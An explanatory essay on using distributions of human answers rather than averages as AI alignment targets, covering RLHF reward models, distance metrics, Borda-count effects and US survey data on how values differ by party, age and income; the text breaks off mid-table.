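# Distributions rather than averages as AI alignment targets: representing how values differ by income, age and party

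## What it means to make a distribution the target

An alignment target is the specification of human values or preferences that developers train an AI system towards and judge it against. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines it more strictly as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, which training then approximately optimises. For most language models the target is an aggregate, because developers collect many people's judgments of the model's responses and fit one scale of quality to all of them. A distributional target keeps the disagreement by recording what share of a stated population holds each possible answer, and developers compare the model with those shares.

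Targeting a distribution of answers gives the same result as targeting a single answer for a question like the boiling point of water, but a different result for questions like abortion or public spending, where a large part of the population would reject any single answer the model gave.

### Why standard training gives each response one score

The usual way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate some written demonstrations. They have it produce two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Asking for a comparison is practical because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun,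 2026).

From many such comparisons the developers train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, annotators are predicted to split evenly between them. If annotators pick response A over response B in 70% of comparisons, the best fit puts A's score about 0.85 above B's. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

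The score in that formula depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, this assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. A 70–30 split therefore yields the same gap in scores whether seventy people firmly want A and thirty firmly want B, or all hundred waver between the two. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, still includes a reward model of this kind, a 72-billion-parameter language model with one linear layer on top to produce the score. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but also assumes that each response has one underlying score.

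A model trained this way still has a probability for every response it might give, but this distribution need not match the population's. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and annotators split 70–30 in favor of A, as above. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for the best solution, a penalty weight of 1 leaves the trained model giving A 70% of the time, in line with the annotators. A weight of 0.1 leaves it giving A 99.98% of the time. Developers choose the weight to keep training stable, and the match with public opinion at a weight of 1 is a coincidence of this simple case.

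### One survey question as a target

A distributional target is P(answer | question, group), the probability of each answer given the question and the group answering it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) illustrates this with a survey question about how much priority the US federal government should give to spending more on education to benefit future generations. Of the respondents, 53.8% called this a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done.

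Those four numbers are the target. A point estimate replaces them with a single value. One such estimate is the majority choice, "a top priority", which 46% of respondents did not pick. Another is the mean, which is 1.62 if the answers are numbered 1 to 4, a value no respondent could choose. The mean would be the same if 38% had picked the first answer and 62% the second, with no opponents.

The definition of a distribution includes the group it describes, even when that group is left unstated. The item comes from the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* (2019), which sampled 2,524 US adults, nationally representative, between 11 and 23 December 2018. The 53.8% therefore describes US adults in that month, and the shares change with the group. In the report's chapter on policy, *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers*, 66%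 of Democrats and people who lean Democratic call education spending a top priority, against 36% of Republicans and Republican leaners. Lower-income adults choose that answer much more often than richer ones, mostly because of differences among Republicans. A subgroup such as Republicans with family incomes under $30,000 therefore has its own distribution, which neither the party figure nor the income figure provides.

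Jo's training goal is to make the distance between the model's distribution over answers (Q) and the human distribution (P) small on every question. P is estimated from a sample, so it contains error.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching a population's answers is only one way for a model to represent disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that RLHF fits models to an "average" preference and treats variation between people as noise. They define three alternatives: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a made-up question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

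An Overton-pluralistic model lays out all three positions in its reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable at a given time. The model is judged on whether it includes every reasonable position, regardless of how many people hold each one. A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective it is explicitly given, such as "put access for people with limited mobility first". A distributionally pluralistic model, asked the same question many times, argues for broad expansion in 50% of its replies, for exemptions in 30% and for current access in 20%.

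Each aim requires a difficult decision. Overton pluralism requires deciding which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues admit an answer if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", but it is unclear whether the 3.9% on the education item are enough to qualify. A rule that admits too many answers produces false balance. Steerable pluralism requires deciding which perspectives a user may ask for, and a broad one ("answer as a Republican") can easily produce a caricature. Distributional pluralism gives answers in proportion to how many people hold them, so the model will often express a harmful opinion that many people hold unless developers first exclude some answers. It also makes the model's replies vary by chance, which Sorensen and colleagues regard as a fault wherever its behaviour needs tight control. Finally, it requires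 data on how many people hold each answer, which nobody has collected for a great many open-ended questions.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that variety in a model's answers is not evidence of success on any of the three. A model can generate many different positions on car-free streets, some of which no resident holds. Where people largely agree, a distributional target is narrow, so a model that gives widely varied answers misses it.

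### Whose judgments count

Defining a target requires choosing whose values to represent as well as an aim. Wu and Bodhwani treat this choice of people as a separate layer with three options: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by one or more social attributes. The same survey can supply all three, but they are different targets. On education spending, a model that targets US adults should answer "top priority" 54% of the time, while one that targets Republicans should do so 36% of the time.

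Ordinary RLHF also has a reference population, though developers seldom describe it as one. Klingefjord and colleagues note that in practice the comparisons come from a small set of paid contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller set of the developer's employees. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these annotators from the system's end users and from people who are affected by the system but never use it. In their example of a model that helps write clinical notes, physicians are the users and patients are the people affected. A target built from either the physicians' or the patients' judgments would be defensible, and the two could differ a good deal.

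Choosing whose distribution to match is harder still for a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues raise the question for products like ChatGPT but leave it open. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a widely used test set, from Pew surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they conclude that alignment depends on whom a model is measured against, so it is not a single quantity that a developer can keep improving. On abortion, for example, no model can match both Democrats and Republicans.

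The levels do connect arithmetically. If every member of the population belongs to exactly one group, the population's distribution is a weighted sum of the groups' distributions:

P(answer | question) = Σ over groups g of w(g) × P(answer | question, g)

Here w(g) is the group's share of the population, and the weights add up to 1. With the party figures on education spending, an electorate with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would have 0.5 × 66% + 0.5 × 36% = 51% calling it a top priority. One with six Democrats for every four Republicans would have 54%. The sum doesn't work for overlapping groups, such as Republicans and people under 30, because young Republicans would count twice. The group distributions also can't be recovered from the total, because many different sets of them add up to the same result. A model can therefore match the population and still be wrong about every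 group in it.

Choosing the weights also involves a judgment. Population shares are right for estimating how common a view is. Someone who wants small groups to have more say may prefer equal weights, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that the effect of equal weights depends on how one defines the groups, because splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one changes their mind.

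### How far apart two distributions are

"Close to the target" needs a measure, and researchers mainly use three. Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ over answers of |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = ½(P + Q):

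JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ over answers of P × log(P / M)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing P and Q each with their average instead of with each other. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

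Both measures ignore the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If every person answers "A great deal", a model that always selects "A fair amount" has the same total variation distance from the human answers as a model that always selects "Not at all". The researchers therefore use Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by the number of steps it moves along the scale, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other.

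The education item, rounded to whole percentages, provides an example. Suppose two models both understate "top priority" by 20 points. One adds the missing points to the neighbouring answer, and the other adds them to the answer at the far end of the scale.

| | US adults | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority | 54% | 34% | 34% |
| Important, not top | 34% | 54% | 34% |
| Lower priority | 8% | 8% | 8% |
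| Should not be done | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| Total variation | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon (base-2 logs) | – | 0.033 | 0.074 |
| Wasserstein | – | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Total variation is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20 for both the near miss and the far miss. Wasserstein distance is 0.20 for the near miss, which moves 0.20 of the probability by one step, and 0.60 for the far miss, which moves the same amount by three steps. Jensen–Shannon also separates the two models, but it does so because the far miss makes a rare answer six times as likely, and its value would be the same wherever on the scale that answer stood.

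To compare questions with different numbers of answers, Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value, the number of answers minus one, and subtract the result from 1. The near miss then scores 0.93 and the far miss 0.80. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, call this the standard metric in the field. The metric treats all steps as equal, which is questionable. Going from "a lower priority" to "should not be done" looks like a bigger change of mind than going from "top" to "important", yet both count as one step. Refusals have no place on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues compare them separately.

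For answers with no natural order, such as things people read besides books, Jo uses total variation distance. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance, Jensen–Shannon distance and an equal blend of the two. None of these measures ensures that a model represents a rare view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people's answers split 70–20–10 and the model's split 70–30–0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten gave.

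### Three uses of the same distribution

Whether a model hits the target depends on what the model is for. The simplest use is to describe a population. Jo imagines a Californian voter who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure. The correct answer is the likely share of votes on each side, which a model can state as percentages without simulating individual voters. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to produce individual answers in the same proportions.

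Answering users is a different task, and hardly anyone wants an assistant that draws its replies at random from the education shares. It would tell about one user in twenty-five that the government should not raise spending at all, and might tell the same user something else the next day. Santurkar and colleagues call their test set a probe of model behaviour and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. A reply can still use the distribution by setting out the main positions and roughly how many people hold each, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a remedy for false balance. But a developer can infer little from the distribution about what a particular user wants. Predicting one person well is a separate achievement from representing a population well, and Wu and Bodhwani decline to count either as evidence of the other.

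Some decisions bind many people at once, such as a default setting, a moderation rule or a street plan. Only one option can take effect, so the distribution becomes the input to a further rule for choosing. Wu and Bodhwani separate this step from description, holding that a model that estimates public opinion should preserve the shares, whereas a policy built for fairness may deliberately favour whichever group it would otherwise serve worst. In the car-free example, if the city follows the largest bloc, it will expand the streets broadly, against the first choice of half the residents. It might keep the exemptions if it instead gives priority to the people with most to lose. A more accurate estimate of the 50/30/20 split would not settle which rule the city should use.

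## What is lost when preferences are averaged

Suppose 100 people compare two responses, A and B. Sixty of them value A 1 point more than B, and the other forty value B 3 points more than A. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but people value B more on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points.

Developers who train a standard reward model on these comparisons use only which response each person preferred. The Bradley–Terry gap that fits a 60% win rate is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of A, so the reward model ranks A higher even though the other response has the higher average utility. The gap would be the same whether the forty cared thirty times as much as the sixty or equally.

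*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case, a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about other topics than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

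Calling B better on average assumes that one person's 3 points are worth three times another person's 1 point. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people has no grounds for calling the reward model's ranking a mistake, but can still object that a single score leaves out the forty people who disagree. A distributional target of 60% and 40% includes those people, but not how much they care.

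### How a 60% majority becomes 98% of the answers

How far reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards A depends on the weight of the drift penalty. For two responses the best solution has a simple form, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In the example it is:

share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1 / penalty weight)

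If the starting model gives both responses equally often, a penalty weight of 1 leaves the odds at 1.5 to 1, and the trained model answers 60/40. A weight of 0.1 raises 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58, and the model answers about 98/2. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of weights at 0.01 to 0.1, where even a slim majority can take over:

| Annotators who prefer A | A's share, weight 1 | A's share, weight 0.1 | A's share, weight 0.01 |
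|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The 98% comes from dividing a fixed reward gap by a training setting and does not estimate anything about the population. Forty people in a hundred still prefer B, and the developer has no more evidence for A than before.

Researchers disagree about why models lose variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss to the goal of maximising expected reward, a pressure that the penalty only counteracts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports the second explanation. It shows that without the penalty, a 51–49 split in preferences is enough for the best solution to give the majority's response every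 time. But Slocum and colleagues identify a real defect in the penalty. It both rewards variety and ties the model to its starting point, so a developer who raises its weight to get more variety also gets a model that learns less from the annotators.

That tie matters because starting models rarely give two responses equal probability. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, a penalty weight of 1 yields 14% rather than 60%. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, an open language model, it very often gave one response in the pair nearly all the probability. They suspect this happens because the responses differ in length. A response's probability is the product of its word-by-word probabilities, so a long response is less likely than a short one.

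All of this assumes that training reaches its optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues expect to reduce the bias without removing it. They add that reward models usually fit their data imperfectly, and that a weight below 1 may then partly correct the scores. The formula therefore explains why models lean towards the majority, but the size of that lean has to be measured on finished models.

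### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With three or more responses, the one a reward model ranks highest need not be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model, trained on pooled comparisons, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. The result covers any "hidden context", their term for information that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received.

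The proof assumes a finite list of responses, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. It concerns only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

Adding a response C to the example shows the effect. The sixty rank the responses A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
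|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now wins, although 60% of people rank A first and A beats each rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. Here the failure favours the response with the higher average utility, but only because of where C falls in the two rankings, not because of the preference strengths of 1 and 3.

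Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the table puts B about 0.31 above A. If the model starts out giving each response equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained model would give B about 95% of the time. "Collapse onto the majority" is accurate for two responses, but in general training collapses onto the Borda winner. The match at a weight of 1 also disappears. The model would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, even though nobody ranks C first.

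Borda rankings also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, with A and B equally common, A returns to first place. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, stress that unlimited data does not fix this. Their example is a Pew question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. After estimating a reward for each answer within each party group, they found that "not at all likely", the last of four answers, had the highest average reward, while the third answer had the highest Borda count. A modest change in the mix of compared answers, a total variation distance of 0.2, was enough to change the Borda winner.

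The same researchers show how Borda count can favor a middling option. In their example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count because they win just over half their comparisons against each of the other two. The developer never decided on this compromise, though some people would call it sensible, and a different sample of responses could have produced a different result.

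Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking agrees with average utility when people's departures from the average are independent of each other and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The 60/40 example doesn't meet this condition because its departures are lopsided, with many people slightly on one side of the average and fewer far out on the other. In such cases, Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average of utilities would. That hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

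Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the sixty claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 40% and A would win.

### Measuring how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the missing preference strengths from the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, if each person picks the response they value more.

The reward model can do better if people are somewhat inconsistent. Suppose each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, so that someone with a mild preference often picks the other response. The sixty, with a gap of 1, then choose A 73% of the time, while the forty, with a gap of 3, choose B 95% of the time. A wins only 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 46% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks B first because the sixty's inconsistent choices reveal that their preference is weak. But this result depends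 on how closely choices follow preferences. If the noise were half as large, A would win 53% of comparisons and rank first again. A developer who has one comparison per person cannot tell which case applies.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and write s for the sharpness of people's choices. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

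(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so for some population the best policy would give people about 2.5 times as much as the method does. For RLHF, the worst-case distortion is at least about twice this bound when s is large, even without a penalty. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the bound keeps growing as people become more consistent, because perfectly consistent choices contain no information about how strong their preferences are. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

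One remedy is to ask the same person about the same pair many times. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeats would recover that person's utilities, up to a constant. Asking about strength directly takes less effort. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They argue that choice rates can badly misstate importance. Nearly everyone picks the version without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone picks accurate health advice over dangerous advice, so both improvements look equally large.

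Whitfill and Slocum collected payment judgments on more than 25,000 pairs, and the annotators reported spending 6–10% longer on each. A model trained on these judgments predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins alone. This is good evidence that the amounts are more than noise, though the test favours a model trained on the same kind of answer. It leaves open how to compare amounts between people. Whitfill and Slocum aim at a single preference, the developer's, and they propose putting annotators on one scale by dividing each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts. This would also erase any real difference in how much two people care overall.

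### Telling disagreement from inconsistency and uncertainty

So far the 60/40 split has meant that people disagree, but it can also arise in other ways. All hundred people might waver, each choosing A 60% of the time. Or the developer might have only ten comparisons, six of them for A, which is too few to know the true split.

Asking people the same question twice helps show whether they disagree with each other or waver individually. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, everyone repeats their earlier answer, but two people picked at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead each person chooses A 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, they match their own earlier answer 52% of the time, the same rate at which they match another person's. Most real data should fall between these two cases.

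The developer's uncertainty is different because it shrinks as more people answer. Six choices of A out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%, whereas 600 out of 1,000 narrow the range to about 57–63%. Siththaranjan and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from limited data, which disappears with infinite data, from variation due to hidden context, which remains. Sampling a trained model's answers many times cannot distinguish the two, because a model that gives A 60 times in 100 may have learned an accurate split or very little. Retraining it on answers from a fresh group of people would help to show which.

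Developers seldom ask people to make the same judgment twice, but the few repeated answers available suggest that people are often inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and picked the same response 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each person chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. Agreement was 74% where people had first called one response "much" better and 59% where they had said "slightly". This fits the idea that weak preferences are less stable, but the sample is too small to establish it.

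Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 20% of near-identical pairs, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call such a rating a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it. They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

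Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 exact repeats with large gaps as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. That division rests largely on their interpretation of the content, because repetition shows that an answer is unstable but not why.

Consistent answers can hide differences in how people interpret a question. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will give the same answers each time, and their disagreement will look stable even though they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical checks to find items that work differently across groups. Without these, a developer may record a difference in vocabulary between two groups as a difference in values.

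### When an average or a majority is enough

Averages work well where people agree, which is an obvious objection to distributional targets. Brodkey and colleagues make this precise by taking the utility that members of a group would get if each received their own favourite response, and subtracting the utility of the best single policy for the whole group. The smaller this shortfall, the less their method, which learns from comparisons, can lose. When nearly everyone shares a favourite that the model can give, the loss approaches zero as data accumulates. The objection therefore holds for many prompts, and a distributional target has little downside there because the distribution is narrow. But a developer has to measure disagreement to find out which prompts these are, and a single score per response does not contain that information.

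Another objection is that some variation is error, which a model should not copy. This noise also makes a minority look larger than it is. If each person picks their real favourite 80% of the time, a population split 67–33 will appear split 60–40. Slocum and colleagues accept that overweighting the majority somewhat can help when ratings are noisy, because it cancels random mistakes, as a majority vote does. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they trained on, and they report that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise.

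However, majority voting cancels errors only if they are unrelated to the answer. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

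Cleaning the data can also change which option leads. In the noisy choices above, B led because the sixty wavered. If a developer replaced each person's answers with their usual favourite, the inconsistency would disappear and A would lead again. Keeping the repeated answers and estimating the noise is safer than deleting it.

A model should not copy vote shares on questions of fact. If 30% of a population holds a false belief, a model that copies vote shares will state it in 30% of its replies. Amplifying the majority view misrepresents values, but it helps on questions of fact. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Variety can still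 help a model find a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. A model that always tries the more popular technique will never solve the problem if only the other one works.

Many contested questions mix facts with values. Slocum and colleagues open with a made-up survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. These shares are the relevant data for the value question of how much cost or government involvement people would accept in return for less inequality, but evidence has to settle how much each policy would reduce it. A survey that asks only for the "best" policy merges the two questions, so a developer who wants a target for values has to ask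 them separately.

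## How much values differ by party and age

A model needs a separate target for each group only where the groups answer differently, and researchers seem to disagree about how often that happens in the United States. In 2019, Pew Research Center found Democrats and Republicans 39 percentage points apart, on average, across thirty questions about political values. *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) traced only 1.4% of Americans' disagreement about values to party. Part of the contrast comes from differences in the questions and years, but much of it comes from how the two figures are calculated.

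### From a gap to a share of disagreement

Desmet and Wacziarg's figure is a between-group share, or F_ST, a measure they borrowed from population genetics. It starts from the chance that two people picked at random give different answers to a question:

D = 1 − Σ over answers of (share giving that answer)²

F_ST compares this chance inside the groups, averaged by group size, with the chance in the whole population:

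F_ST = 1 − (average D within groups) / (D in the whole population)

The education-spending question is an example of how this works, again with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On that question, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans answered "top priority", and every other answer counts as "no".

1. In the whole population 51% say yes, so D = 1 − 0.51² − 0.49² = 0.500.
2. Among Democrats D is 0.449 and among Republicans 0.461, which averages 0.455.
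3. F_ST = 1 − 0.455 / 0.500 = 0.09.

Party accounts for 9% of the disagreement on the question, although the parties are 30 points apart. Two random Americans differ 50% of the time, and two members of the same party still differ 45% of the time.

For two groups of equal size whose answers average 50%, F_ST is the square of the gap g between them. One group is at 50% plus g/2 and the other at 50% minus g/2, so D is ½ − g²/2 within each group and ½ overall. The difference, g²/2, divided by the overall ½ gives g².

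| Gap between two equal groups | F_ST | Correct guesses about a person's answer, knowing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% | 55% |
| 30 points | 9% | 65% |
| 39 points | 15% | 70% |
| 60 points | 36% | 80% |

Someone who didn't know the group would guess right half the time. A 39-point gap and a 15% share can describe the same answers, although the gap sounds much larger.

The rule changes when opinion is lopsided or the groups differ in size. Two equal groups at 95% and 85% have an F_ST of 2.8%, rather than the 1% that a 10-point gap gives when opinion is evenly split, because there is less total disagreement. A small minority can disagree strongly with everyone else and barely affect F_ST. If one group is a tenth of the population and opinion overall is evenly split, a 39-point gap gives 5.5%, rather than the 15% it would give with equal groups.

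For a distributional target, the gap between groups is usually more useful than F_ST. On a yes/no question, the gap equals the total variation distance between the two groups' answers. A model that gives the national distribution for both parties is off by half the gap for each, or 15 points on education spending. F_ST is better for judging how much you can learn about a person from their group, which is usually little.

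### Eleven ways of dividing Americans

Desmet and Wacziarg used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their norms, values and attitudes since 1972. They took 76 questions that recur throughout the period to 2016, on subjects such as religion, sex, free speech, crime, public spending, confidence in institutions and satisfaction with life. On the average question, two random respondents disagreed 49% of the time. The researchers then divided respondents in eleven ways and calculated F_ST for each, averaged over the questions:

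| Division | 1972–73 | 1996–98 | 2016 | Average, 1972–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Religion | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Age | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Family income (fifths) | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Work status | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Ethnicity | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Region | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Party | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
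| Race | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Urban or rural | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Party ranked eighth of the eleven divisions over the whole period, behind both age and income, but by 2016 it was second only to religion. Under the squared-gap rule, the 2016 figures correspond to gaps of about 15 points for party and about 11 for age. These equivalents are rough, because many questions have more than two answers and most divisions have more than two groups.

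The rows can't be added up, because attributes such as education and income are correlated. Desmet and Wacziarg also predicted each answer from all eleven attributes at once. Together the attributes explained 15.5% of the variation in answers in 1972–73, 11.4% in 1996–98 and 15.1% in 2016. Age remained among the more informative attributes with the others held constant, so it isn't merely a stand-in for education or party. But this method adds up a separate effect for each attribute, so it would miss a pattern like the one in education spending, where income matters mostly among Republicans. Cells defined by several attributes could therefore explain more.

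Some of the unexplained 85% is probably due to inconsistent answers rather than disagreement. Suppose two equal groups are 39 points apart on a yes/no question, and one answer in ten is the opposite of what the person thinks. The measured gap shrinks to 31 points and F_ST falls from 15% to 10%, because the mistakes add variation within both groups. Noisy surveys therefore partly explain small between-group shares, though correcting for noise on this scale would still leave most of the variation within groups.

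Across the eleven divisions, groups differed most on free speech, sexual morality and religious behaviour, and least on marriage. They also differed relatively little on national spending, but the parties differed widely on education spending, which a developer who relied on the average would miss.

Party's share fell to a low of 1.0% around 1990 and then more than doubled, while age's share roughly halved between 1972 and 2016. The published version of the study, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021), extends the data to 2018. It reports that divides by religion and political orientation grew, those by income and race followed a mild U-shape, and those by gender and between town and country stayed flat or shrank. These trends are close to those in the 2018 working paper, but the two versions differ more on overall disagreement. The working paper calls it remarkably stable, while the published version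 describes it as rising in recent decades. In the working paper's figures, the chance that two people disagree rose from 48.2% in 1993 to 49.9% in 2008–10 and then fell to 49.1% in 2016, so any increase by 2016 was small.

Even small differences in values between groups may do harm. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, Desmet and Wacziarg cite their earlier finding that countries with larger cultural divides between ethnic groups have more civil conflict and fewer public goods, even though those divides are small in most places.

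### Why Pew's party gap is larger

Pew has asked ten of its questions about political values since 1994. The average gap between the parties on those ten grew from 15 points in 1994 to 36 points in 2017. Under the squared-gap rule, these gaps correspond to shares of about 2% and 13%. The 39-point gap in 2019 comes from a different set of thirty questions, so it does not show a further rise. On those thirty questions, Pew also found average gaps of 17 points by race, 10 by age and 10 by education.

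The party gap was thus about four times as wide as the age gap, and squaring the gaps makes party look fifteen times as important. In the General Social Survey, party's share was less than twice that of age even in 2016. Survey dates explain little of this difference, because the 2016 survey took place just a year before Pew measured a 36-point gap.

The choice of questions probably explains much more. Pew asked about political values, which parties compete over, whereas the General Social Survey also covers life satisfaction and confidence in institutions. Party is the widest of these divides on contested political questions, but not necessarily on values in general. If users mostly ask an assistant about religion, family or work, a test made up of political questions would exaggerate how much party matters and could miss differences by age or education.

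### Divisions inside each party

Pew's newest study, *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 10,357 US adults in November 2025. It used cluster analysis, which puts people with similar answers together, to sort them into nine groups. The sorting used 30 questions about government, economics, immigration, elected officials and other topics, but not party. The study then compared the groups' views, also using other surveys of the same people.

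| Group | Share of adults | Abortion should be illegal in all or most cases | Americans have little or no control over their financial success | There should be a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants |
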